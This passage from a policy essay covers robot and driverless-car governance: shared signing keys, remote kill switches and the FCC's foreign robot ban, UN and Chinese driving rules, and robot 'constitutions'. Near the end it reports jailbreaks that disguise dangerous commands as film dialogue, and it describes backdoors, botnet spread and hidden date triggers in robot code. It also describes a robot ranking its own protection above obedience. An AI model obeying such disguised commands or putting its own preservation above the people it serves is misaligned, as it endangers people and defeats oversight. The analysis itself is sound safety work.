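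Makers can also keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs packages but does not release the key. An intruder in the maker's network may still be able to make the device sign his own package, but only until staff remove his access.

### Three signatures out of five

A maker can also give signing keys to five people and set its robots to reject any update with fewer than three valid signatures. In the simplest version, each robot stores the five matching public keys and counts the valid signatures.

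Another version splits a single key among the five holders. Suppose the key is 7, and the maker hides it in the curve y = 7 + 2x + 3x², whose height at x = 0 is 7. Each holder gets one of the heights at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three of these points fix the curve and reveal the key. Two points give no information about the key, because a curve of this kind can pass through both and have any height at x = 0. Real systems use enormous numbers and a special arithmetic, and some let each holder produce part of a signature so that no computer ever holds the whole key.

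Suppose each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, and each holder is reachable 90% of the time. There are ten ways to choose three keys out of five, so the chance that a thief gets exactly three is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.0000098

or about one in 100,000, and the chance of four or five adds almost nothing. The chance that at least three holders are reachable is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

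| Signatures needed | Chance in a year that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that an urgent patch can be signed at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 20 | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 59% |

Requiring three of five keys is better than relying on a single key on both counts. But these figures assume that the holders' problems are independent, and they rarely are. If all five work in one building and keep their keys on the same model of laptop, one break-in or one flaw could expose them all. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of such an event makes the theft of three keys about 100 times as likely as in the table. And if there is a 2% chance that something makes all five holders unreachable together, an urgent patch can be signed only 97.2% of the time.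 An event like the San Francisco blackout, which also cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities, could both create the need for a patch and keep the holders from signing it.

Holders can also all make the same mistake. If all five rely on one build server's description of the package, an intruder on that server can collect signatures from five honest holders for a malicious update. At least some holders should build the package themselves from the source code and compare fingerprints. It also helps if the holders work for different organisations, for example two at the maker, one at the operator, one at a testing laboratory and one at the regulator. The maker's two holders could not then approve an update on their own, but the regulator could block one only if two other holders also refused to sign.

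Shared signing delays urgent patches. In the earlier example of 200,000 care robots, a fault injured 20 people a day and an intruder could injure 5,000 people in a day. If collecting three signatures takes two hours longer than using one key, each urgent patch leads to about 1.7 extra injuries. Moving from one key to three out of five cuts the yearly chance of a malicious update from 1% to almost nothing, which prevents about 50 injuries a year on average, or 45 if the keys share the one-in-1,000 weakness. The delay would cancel that gain only if the maker needed about 30 urgent patches a year. All the numbers in this example are invented. Waymo's school-bus fix took 18 days from decision to last car, which is far longer than signing takes.

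A maker can reduce the delay further by requiring fewer signatures for orders that only restrict the robots. For example, one signature could be enough to keep robotaxis off flooded roads, a restriction Waymo imposed within a day, while three would be needed to lift it. This is riskier with care robots, because a thief with one signing key could leave 200,000 people without help. One signature should therefore switch off at most one function in a limited number of homes.

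A dispatcher should be able to undo an update at any hour without waiting for signatures. The people who sign updates can allow this by approving the return to the old version when they approve the new one. That approval should expire after a few weeks, because by then the old version may have a widely known security hole.

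## Remote access by foreign makers and intruders

The company that holds a robot's signing key is often in another country. Politicians and journalists tend to call the resulting danger a "kill switch", but they use the phrase for four different things.

| What people call a kill switch | Who can use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support channel: a connection the customer knows about, for updates, diagnosis and remote assistance | The maker, and anyone who steals its credentials | Chinese buses in Norway |
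| Undisclosed channel: a connection the maker built in without telling the customer | The maker, and anyone who finds it | Unitree's robot dogs |
| Security flaw: a mistake that lets strangers in | Anyone who finds it before the maker fixes it | Household robots in early 2026 |
| Deliberate shutdown: a decision to disable machines that work | Usually the maker, through its support channel | Farm machines stolen in Ukraine |

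Only the deliberate shutdown is an actual case of interference. The others make interference possible, and each needs its own remedy. A patch fixes a security flaw but leaves open the support channel, which is intentional and is usually how the patch is delivered.

### Flaws and undisclosed channels

In 2025 two researchers found that Unitree had shipped its Go1 robot dog with a remote connection that buyers did not know about. The connection gave access to the dog's cameras and full control of its movements, according to the National Law Review. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that one of the researchers, Makris, said they could not tell whether Unitree meant to build a surveillance tool or had been sloppy. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called the connection intentional. The code alone can rarely settle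 such a dispute, because the same code could result from carelessness or spying. Records of who used the connection would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them.

Unitree's humanoids also had two problems, according to *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate*, the security firm Alias Robotics' account of its own work. A flaw let an attacker take control of the robot remotely, and the robot continuously sent operational data to a remote server without clear notice to the user. A patch can fix the flaw, but Unitree may have designed the robot to send the data, so stopping the transfer requires a change of policy or a blocked connection.

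An attacker who controlled one of these humanoids could also scan for others nearby, so a takeover might spread from robot to robot in what US officials called a "humanoid botnet". If each hijacked robot took over one more every ten minutes, an attacker who started with one robot in a warehouse of 500 would control them all in about an hour and a half. Even if the operator disconnected its control centre from the internet in the first minute, it could still lose the fleet, because the takeover would spread directly between robots.

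In the third case, in early 2026, a single vulnerability exposed thousands of home robots around the world to strangers, who could have watched live camera feeds, listened through the microphones and seen detailed floor plans, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*. According to the National Law Review, up to 7,000 robots were reportedly affected.

These findings are good evidence that some foreign robots are badly secured, but much weaker evidence that foreign governments control those robots, because none of the findings shows a maker or a state using the access against a customer.

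### Norwegian buses and Ukrainian harvesters

Two cases from outside robotics bear more directly on what a maker can do on purpose. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, examined two electric buses in a mine, where outside signals could not reach them, to learn what their makers could do remotely. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was an older bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could reach each of its buses over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop a bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

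Ruter reported that Yutong could shut down its bus remotely, but reported no attempt to do so. The access was through a support channel of the kind Waymo has to every one of its cars. The VDL bus was safer from a remote shutdown because it has to be taken to a workshop for new software.

Farm machines stolen from Ukraine have been shut down remotely. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. Some were taken more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't start them because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source was a local businessman it did not name.

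If the account is right, a remote lock can work across a front line in wartime. Here the dealer used it against thieves, and few people would object. But the same lock could be used against a customer who has missed a payment, or one whose government is in a dispute with the maker's government. The maker in this case was an American company whose locks already frustrate farmers who want to repair their own tractors.

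### The American listing of July 2026

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Equipment on the list cannot get a new authorisation, so nobody can legally import, market or sell new models. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) gives the reasoning of security officials convened by the White House, who feared that hostile actors could use the robots to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer" the machines.

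The definition, set out in Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, covers a machine that

- moves on the ground and works at a distance from its human operator;
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms), including any dock; and
- has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote command.

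That includes humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse vehicles, delivery robots, robotic vacuum cleaners and robotic lawn mowers. It excludes connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots. Drones were already on the list, and a separate Commerce Department rule covers cars with Chinese or Russian links.

The medical exemption includes powered mobility aids, so a care robot that lifts people out of bed might escape the ban if regulators class it as a medical device. A robot vacuum cleaner would still be banned, even though shutting it down remotely would do far less harm.

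Under a rule borrowed from government purchasing, a robot counts as foreign unless it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign, and where the robot was designed does not matter for this test, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

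The test is hard to pass with imported actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints. Morgan Stanley estimated that the actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from Chinese suppliers in 2025 and $58,000 elsewhere, according to 24tv's *Китай вводить нові експортні правила* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Ars Technica. An American company whose only foreign parts were the Chinese actuators would need about $41,000 of American components to pass, and $66,000 from 2029.

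A maker that fails the test can ask the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, for a conditional approval. It must apply by 1 January 2028 and disclose its ownership, its supply chain, and the origin of its design and onboard software. It must also submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, floor space and investment.

The first two approvals went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robot lawn mowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. They have no expiry date but last only as long as the company keeps to its plan and passes updated vetting, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*. By late November, 71 companies had approvals across the four categories of foreign products on the Covered List, and decisions took 24 days on average, according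 to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026).

Makers can still produce, import and sell robots that the FCC authorised before 28 July. But an FCC rule from December 2025 forbids most changes to equipment on the list, which would have blocked even security patches for these older models. The agency therefore issued its *Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class I and Class II Permissive Changes* (2026) on 28 July. Until at least 1 January 2029, the waiver allows authorised robots to receive software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers. Hardware changes need a separate waiver. The FCC granted the first of those for a robot in October, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

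The waiver keeps open the channel through which officials fear a foreign maker might send the robots a harmful instruction. But without the waiver, any intruder could still exploit every flaw found since July. Keeping the channel open seems the better choice, because the flaws are proven and the maker's hostility is so far only suspected.

### The argument for keeping foreign robots out

The case for excluding foreign robots has four premises: makers keep access to the robots they sell, a government can compel a maker to use that access, the fleets are large enough for this to matter, and keeping foreign robots out removes the risk.

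Makers keep remote access to nearly every connected robot they sell, and Ruter's test shows how extensive that access can be. Keeping it is a commercial choice, and a customer with enough buying power can refuse it. For example, a city that orders 300 delivery robots can insist that updates pass through its own server, but a family buying one vacuum cleaner has to accept whatever the maker offers.

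**Governments can compel makers.** China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to three US officials, including the FCC's chairman, alleging that Unitree had taken state funding and had close ties to institutions linked to the Chinese military. From 29 December 2026, China will also require export licences for some legged robots and for related joints and software, according to Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026). It is unclear whether an update for a robot already abroad would need a licence.

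So the premise holds, but it also holds for other governments. A German hospital that uses a humanoid robot from Oregon depends on a foreign maker, and the clearest recent example of a state making a technology company cut off foreigners is the US Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic.

Nobody has publicly shown a government using a robot maker's access against its customers, as sceptics point out, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. A mass shutdown works well only once, because customers would disconnect their machines afterwards, so a government would save it for a crisis.

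Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a government would use such access in a crisis, and that such a crisis has a one-in-20 chance of occurring each year. After three years without an incident, she should still put the chance that it would at 46%. Those three years give her almost no evidence, so her estimate depends on what she believes about that government's motives. Someone who began at 2% would be right to stay near 2%.

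Chinese makers have almost 70% of world sales of four-legged robots, by Beijing's own figures, and Unitree earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad (*China nu mai vrea ca unii dintre cei mai avansați roboți* (2026), a Romanian report citing the Associated Press). But sales are a poor measure of danger, because the harm from a shutdown depends on what the robots do. Stopping 50 robots that carry medicines and meals in one hospital would affect patients within hours, while stopping 5,000 robot dogs in as many laboratories would only annoy their owners. Few American services seem to depend on foreign mobile robots the way that hospital would, at least not yet.

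Supporters of the ban see this as a reason to act now. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* argues that the United States has moved before foreign robots become as embedded in homes and factories as foreign equipment became in telephone networks. This is the best argument for the listing, since it costs much less to keep a machine out than to remove it once people rely on it. The think tank also admits that the ban works as industrial policy. AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that Beijing calls it protectionism. The ban can be both industrial policy and protectionism and still improve security.

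Excluding foreign makers early still raises costs. Sayan Mitra, a robotics professor at the University of Illinois, told CNN that replacing Chinese humanoids with American ones could cost ten times as much, according to 24tv. At that price, some of the researchers who find flaws in these robots will no longer be able to afford one.

The weakest premise is that exclusion removes the risk. Robots authorised before July stay in homes and on sale, and their makers can still access them. An American robot can have the same kind of flaw as the household robots of 2026, and an intruder could exploit it wherever the robot was made. An American maker can also shut down its customers' machines, as the Melitopol case suggests.

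American customers can hold a domestic maker to account more easily, though only after harm has occurred. An American court can order the maker to hand over its logs or restore a service, but it would struggle to enforce such an order in Hangzhou, where Unitree is based.

The larger problem is that the 65% test measures where a robot's parts come from, while the danger depends on who holds the credentials, the update server and the signing key. A robot assembled in Ohio from American parts could pass even if its software were written and updated in Shenzhen, while one assembled in South Korea would fail even if all its software and servers were in California. A new factory in Texas would not change who can log in to the robots. The Department of War does consider where software comes from when it reviews a robot for approval, but a robot that passes the test never goes through that review.

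The Commerce Department's rule for connected cars fits the danger better. It applies to suppliers with links to China or Russia, and its bans begin with the 2027 model year for software and the 2030 model year for connectivity hardware. A similar rule for robots would not cover Swedish lawn mowers. It would need a definition of control that a shell company could not easily evade, and would be harder to enforce than a rule based on the cost of parts.

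### Doing without the maker's access

Customers can also reduce the danger themselves, whatever country the robot comes from.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the robot locally, with no outside connection | Remote commands, remote updates and data leaving the building | No remote assistance, no reasoning on the maker's servers, and patches by hand |
| Route all traffic through the customer's own gateway | Sudden commands, if staff hold messages back and check them | Staff who can do the checking, and a maker willing to let them read the messages |
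| Require the customer's signature as well as the maker's on each update | Software changes by the maker alone | Slower patches |
| Fit a stop and a lowering control that need no software | Injury when the robot stops | Extra hardware, and the service still ends |

Local-only operation is the most thorough of these and suits a warehouse or factory, where staff are on site and tasks repeat. It is harder for a care company with 500 robots in 500 flats. If a technician needs half an hour per robot, including travel, installing one patch takes 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work. Until they are patched, the robots remain open to anyone within Bluetooth or Wi-Fi range, because cutting the mobile connection does not block local wireless access.

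A gateway is a reasonable compromise for such a company. Ruter considered a similar system for its buses, which would delay incoming signals so that staff could examine an update before it reached the vehicles. The delay has to be short for urgent fixes, and staff can learn little from an update if the maker encrypts it and keeps the key.

None of these measures detects harmful code installed at the factory. A program can contain an instruction to stop on a certain date, and that instruction will run even if the robot has no network connection. Testers can expose a simple date trigger by setting the robot's clock forward, but this would not reveal a trigger that waits for an unusual combination of events. Somebody has to read the code to find those, and the robot's neural networks cannot be read in this way.

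## Who writes the rules for robot behaviour, and in what form

People can write down what a robot ought to do, even though nobody can read its neural network line by line to find out what it will do. These rules take four forms, with different authors and consequences.

| Form of rule | Who usually writes it | What happens if a robot breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Legislators and regulators | A company or person may face a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a permit |
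| Technical standard | Committees of officials, engineers and companies | The product may fail its approval, if a law refers to the standard |
| Limit in code | Engineers at the maker or operator | The robot can break it only if the code or its data are wrong |
| Written principle | Staff at the company that trains the model | Nothing, until somebody notices and corrects the model |

A model has to interpret a written principle, but not a limit in code. The maker either trains the model to follow the principle or puts it in the prompt, the text the model receives with its task.

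### One rule in four forms

Nearly everyone accepts that a robot should keep clear of an emergency scene so that firefighters and ambulance crews can work unobstructed. Every way of writing this rule leaves out part of that purpose.

California law requires a company to direct its fleet away from an area within two minutes of an official's message. The state can check whether the company met the deadline and punish it if it didn't. But the duty begins only when an official sends the message, so it does not cover the first minutes after a crash, when only bystanders are there.

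**Technical standard.** In April 2026 Britain proposed guidance on this point for the new UN driving rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Under the proposal, a driving system must be able to detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents", for example to pull over, give way or avoid a particular road. These may be lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. An examiner can test this on a track with an actor in uniform. But the rule now covers instructions, so it would not apply to a hose lying across an empty street. A maker may also comply by having remote staff step in, so a car could pass on an ordinary day and still block a fire engine during a blackout.

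To write a limit in code, an engineer needs a centre, a radius and an end time. Suppose the operator draws a circle with a radius of 150 metres around a fire for one hour. Every car that receives the boundary and knows its own position will stay out. But the nearest working hydrant may be 200 metres away, and a car that stops at 151 metres may block the street the second fire engine needs. A 300-metre radius would cover the hydrant but close four times the area. Whatever the radius, the code does not include the reason for the circle.

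A written principle such as "Stay out of the way of emergency workers" states the purpose that a specific rule leaves out. A model that follows it might notice a fire hose, reverse out of the street and respond to a neighbour's wave. But it might also mistake a film set for an emergency or fail to recognise a paramedic without a uniform, and nobody can list its mistakes in advance.

An operator can combine a geofence with a written principle that the robot's model applies. Suppose officials send messages for half of all scenes, the geofence works 98% of the time when they do, and the model judges 85% of scenes correctly. Out of 100 scenes, the geofence alone would fail at 51 and the principle alone at 15. Together they would fail at about eight, if their mistakes are unrelated. This works only if the model can add caution but cannot override the geofence.

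### The UN driving rules

On 24 June 2026, after about ten years of work, the UN forum where governments agree vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving. The texts have matching technical requirements but rest on different treaties, because countries let cars onto the market in different ways (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

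The European Union, Japan and South Korea require type approval, in which a regulator approves a car model before it is sold. Regulations made under a 1958 treaty bind such countries, and each accepts the others' approvals. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own cars. Those two countries and China belong only to a 1998 treaty, whose global technical regulations have no force until a country writes them into its own law. China has also written a national standard.

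| Text | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Nobody, until a country adopts it at home | In the UN registry since 24 June |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Makers seeking approval in countries that apply it | Open to objections until 30 January 2027 |
| GB 44721-2026, China's standard | Makers of level 3 and level 4 vehicles for the Chinese market | Final text published, in force from 1 July 2027 |

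Twelve members voted for the global regulation, including China, the European Union, Russia and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The formal notice for Regulation 185, United Nations (2026), gives governments six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the treaty's parties do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

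Although the United States supports the text, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the country will almost certainly not adopt it as law, partly because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance may include chapters on emergency responders, remote assistance and safety cases, and the agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

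### What a safety case proves

Vehicle rules traditionally set a test and a pass mark. The new UN texts rely more on the maker's safety management, monitoring after sale and a safety case, as Japan's representative told the forum (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The January draft required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". It set no numerical limit, so the maker has to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable.

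A safety case for the emergency-scene rule might contain these claims, with invented figures:

- The car recognises 99% of emergency scenes in time, which track tests support.
- When it recognises one, it leaves or stops out of the way 98% of the time, which simulations support.
- When it fails, remote staff move it promptly nine times out of ten, which last year's call records support.

In 1,000 encounters, about 30 cars would get in the way. Staff would quickly move 27 of them, and the other three would block a crew. The call records are the weak part of this estimate because they come mostly from ordinary days. If a blackout overloaded the staff and they could move only one car in ten, 27 cars would block a crew.

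The number of tests also limits what a maker can claim, as it does when a maker tries out an update on a few robots. To claim with 95% confidence that a car fails at fewer than one in 10,000 fires, the maker would need about 30,000 track tests without a failure, and nobody will stage that many fires. Makers therefore depend on simulation, and the UN texts require them to show that their simulations are credible.

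A safety case suits driving better than a fixed test, because a maker can prepare its cars for a known test and no list of tests covers every street. The company must also state assumptions that an examiner can challenge. But it chooses which hazards to write about. A safety case on construction zones written after Waymo's freeway incidents in spring 2026 could have been sound and still have missed the police roadblock that a Waymo car tried to pass in November.

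The company also has a say in how safety is measured. The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, makers explain how they determine and apply that standard, and no approach is treated as better than another. One maker might use the crash records of drivers without convictions, and another a computer model of an attentive driver's reactions. If the records gave one serious crash per two million kilometres and the model one per 1.2 million, a car that crashed once per 1.5 million would fail by the first measure and pass by the second. Because approvals carry across borders, a maker could apply to whichever authority accepted the easier measure.

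The UN texts also require vehicles to support remote termination, which switches off automated driving until somebody restores authorisation, according to Sandhu and colleagues. A Chinese driverless bus sold in Europe would therefore need a remote shutdown function, which is close to the ability that worried Ruter in Oslo. The requirement is sensible if regulators also control who can use the function, since a fleet that nobody can stop is more dangerous. The texts also assume that a car's software does not learn new driving behaviour on the road.

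The drafters have left several problems for a second phase of work. At a meeting in October, Britain listed requirements that have no matching method of assessment. It also suggested rules for what a car should do when it doesn't get the remote support it expects. Japan raised the concern that when one AI model handles the whole driving task, investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. The European Commission proposed that makers have an emergency recovery plan for failures of a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That proposal comes closest to addressing the problem in San Francisco and Wuhan, where stopping was safe for one car but harmful when many cars did it at once.

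Officials from six governments or blocs chaired the drafting group. Its four secretaries came from the American carmakers' policy council, the world carmakers' association OICA, the Japanese body JASIC and the engineering society SAE International. Outsiders could take part. In May an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and the group postponed the proposal to its July meeting after some members asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. But the group had held 35 meetings in two years, and carmakers can more easily spare staff to attend than a disability charity or a fire brigade can.

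Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the regulations but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology. That seems a fair description, since the regulations leave so much to the maker's argument.

### China's driving standard

China's industry ministry released a safety standard for autonomous driving systems on 4 August 2026. It will bind companies from a fixed date, replacing a voluntary standard from 2024. According to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), it covers cars, buses and lorries with level 3 or level 4 systems, but not automated parking.

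China's mandatory rules for autonomous vehicles are close in content to the UN texts. *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles* (The Standard, 2026) reports that a system must be at least as safe as a "qualified and attentive human driver". Makers must manage safety from design to operation, and test in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Zhang, 2026) reports that makers must also tell users about the system's limits in manuals, on websites and on the car's displays.

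China's representative told the UN forum that the national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. IGARR's *China* (2026) describes assessing the safety case and running conformity tests. An examiner can check more with both than with either alone, because the tests give a company less room to argue and the safety case covers situations that no test includes.

According to TechNode, the standard also covers remote assistance, requiring a car to respond reasonably when communication becomes unstable. Whether this rule would have prevented the Wuhan outage depends on how examiners interpret "reasonably". Stopping in its lane after losing contact may seem reasonable when one car does it on a test track, but less so when many cars do it at once.

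The public could comment on the finished draft only from 17 to 24 June, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026).

### Nine standards for humanoids

China's rules for humanoids are at a much earlier stage. The nine mandatory standards that the ministry proposed on 2 December 2026 are the ethics standard and eight others. According to Stan, some of the eight deal with hardware: chargers, mechanical and electrical safety, and electromagnetic compatibility. The others deal with how the whole machine is managed, what data it records, how it handles sensitive personal information, and its cryptography. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December.

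There is no finished text yet, so people are commenting on whether the work should begin. Once it begins, each project has 18 months to produce a draft, according to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026). If work begins early in 2027, drafts could take until the middle of 2028. At this year's rate, Chinese factories would have made well over 100,000 more robots by then.

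N1 lists the ethics standard's main drafters as the China Electronics Standardization Institute, Peking University and the robot makers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, and an AgiBot co-founder, Peng Zhihui, are also vice-chairs of the ministry's committee on humanoid standards, according to 陈子帅 (2026) in the newspaper 环球时报. More than 120 institutions and companies helped the committee write its overall plan for humanoid standards, according to Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI*.

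Robot makers should help write the rules because they know how their robots fail, but they also have a commercial interest in the details. The proposal would limit "excessive" emotional companionship, and someone has to decide what is excessive. A law can leave the word vague, but a standard may turn it into a number of hours, which the robot's code would enforce with a timer. Hardly any lonely customers would ever reach a limit of eight hours a day, while a limit of one hour would take away much of what a companionship company sells. Makers who help draft the standard therefore have a commercial reason to prefer the higher figure.

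So far the proposal is stricter than a purely self-interested group would probably write. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that a humanoid would have to make clear that it is a machine the whole time it is running, and could not encourage users to depend on it emotionally. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. The last requirement will be hard to apply to care robots. If washing a woman with advanced dementia or lifting her out of bed counts as intimate contact, she may be unable to confirm it, and the drafters will have to decide whether a daughter or a care company may do so for her.

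A week is too short for carers' groups to find this problem and write to the ministry about it. The ministry can allow longer, as it did in August when it gave the public 30 days to comment on a proposed plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). NHTSA also gave Americans 30 days to comment on a complete draft of the UN driving text (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

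### Robot constitutions

Companies write most of the principles that models follow. A robot constitution is a list of such principles in ordinary language. Google DeepMind used one in AutoRT (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), a system that directed more than 20 robots at a time in several office buildings and collected 77,000 trials. A vision model described what a robot's camera showed, a language model proposed tasks, and a model checked each task against the constitution before the robot tried it.

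The constitution began with a ranking adapted from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. A robot must not injure a human, must protect itself unless this would injure a human, and must obey orders unless they conflict with either of those rules. Asimov had put obedience above self-protection, but the researchers reversed the two because harmful orders from people were the more likely problem. They also dropped Asimov's ban on letting a human come to harm through inaction. More specific rules told the robots to avoid tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical devices.

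These choices made sense for one-armed research robots in an office. In a home, the same ranking would let a robot refuse to catch a falling woman because she might damage its arm, and nothing in it would require the robot to help her. The researchers had other safeguards besides the constitution. The robots stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a person who could see them held a physical off-switch.

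DeepMind researchers later built the ASIMOV benchmark to test how well models judge such matters (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*). The benchmark draws on hospital injury reports and on pictures of real places that AI tools edited to show dangerous situations. A model's score is the share of its judgements that agree with people's.

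They also had a language model draft a constitution from the data, look for cases where a rule gave a bad result, and amend the rule. A ban on holding a knife near a person, for example, might gain an exception for helping that person cook. On the test, the best of these constitutions reached 84.3% agreement with people's judgements, more than the human-written constitutions or no constitution.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a companion study, took its questions from 824 works of science fiction. It had a model recall moments when a fictional robot or AI made a critical decision, and turned them into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. People voted on a smaller set to provide the standard.

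| Whose decisions | Agreement with people's votes |
|---|---|
| The fictional robots and AIs | 21.2% |
| A model without a constitution | 79.4% |
| The model with a generated constitution | 95.8% |
| The model under an adversarial prompt, without a constitution | 23.3% |
| The model under an adversarial prompt, with a constitution | 92.3% |

The last two rows matter most for robots in public. Barez describes robots that obeyed dangerous commands disguised as film dialogue. A written constitution seems to protect a model against much of this kind of pressure, but about one answer in 13 was still wrong, and an attacker who fails can try again.

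Answering questions is also easier than acting in time, so *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of ASIMOV that uses generated videos of safe scenes becoming unsafe to test whether a model notices and steps in. This version also tests whether models respect a particular robot's limits, such as the weight it can lift.

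All these scores come from models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. A fleet needs them to do much better. If 200,000 care robots each made 50 safety judgements a day, a model that was right 99.9% of the time would still make 10,000 mistakes daily. Most would be harmless, such as refusing to pass someone the scissors, but the others could cause harm, so the constitution should be backed up by limits in code and a physical stop.

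### A police officer at the door

A principle is hardest to apply when people with some claim to the robot's obedience give conflicting orders. Suppose a man in police uniform stands outside the flat of the woman with the leased care robot and tells the robot to open the door. The maker has trained its robots not to admit strangers. The care company, which leases the robot and so counts as its owner, has told it to let emergency workers in at once. The woman tells it to keep the door shut. A neighbour in the corridor shouts that the man is not a real officer.

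In the United States, police generally need a warrant to enter a home unless an occupant consents or somebody inside needs urgent help. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006) the Supreme Court held that one occupant's consent does not override the refusal of another who is present. But in *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990) it held that officers may rely on consent from somebody they reasonably but wrongly believe to have authority over the home. A robot has no such authority. If its default setting led it to open the door, the officer might later argue that he took this for the woman's permission, and she could lose the protection of the warrant rule.

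The right action therefore depends on facts that the robot has to find out.

| Situation | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| She refuses, and the man mentions no warrant | Leave the door shut and pass on her answer |
| He says he has a warrant | Tell her, ring the police station so that she can check, and leave the door to her without obstructing him |
| She does not respond, and the robot finds her on the floor | Call the emergency number and open the door to the crew the dispatcher confirms |
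| The neighbour calls him an impostor | Treat this as a reason to check his identity, and not as an order |

The woman's decision comes first because it is her home, unless she cannot speak for herself or the law overrides her. The care company's instruction is reasonable for a client who has collapsed but wrong for one who is awake and refusing.

A simple rule to obey the police would be especially dangerous in a fleet, because every copy of a robot would react the same way to a stranger in uniform, whereas human residents vary. A burglar who had fooled one robot would know how to fool them all. Suppose people claiming to be police order such robots to open up 10,000 times a year, and 50 of them are impostors while 200 have come because the resident has collapsed. Robots that obey at once let in all 50 impostors, and next year there will be more impostors. If the robots always refuse, the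 200 collapsed residents must wait for help until somebody breaks the door down. A two-minute call to the dispatcher would keep the impostors out but delay help for the 200. The robot can avoid most of that delay by calling for help as soon as it finds the resident on the floor, so that the dispatcher has confirmed the crew before it arrives.

All four forms of rule apply here. The law decides when police may enter, and a standard could define how an officer proves his identity to a machine. Code can stop the robot from opening the door until the resident agrees or the dispatcher sends a valid confirmation, and a pretext such as a film script cannot override that check. The principle covers what remains, such as telling a frightened woman truthfully who is outside.

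### Who should rank the orders

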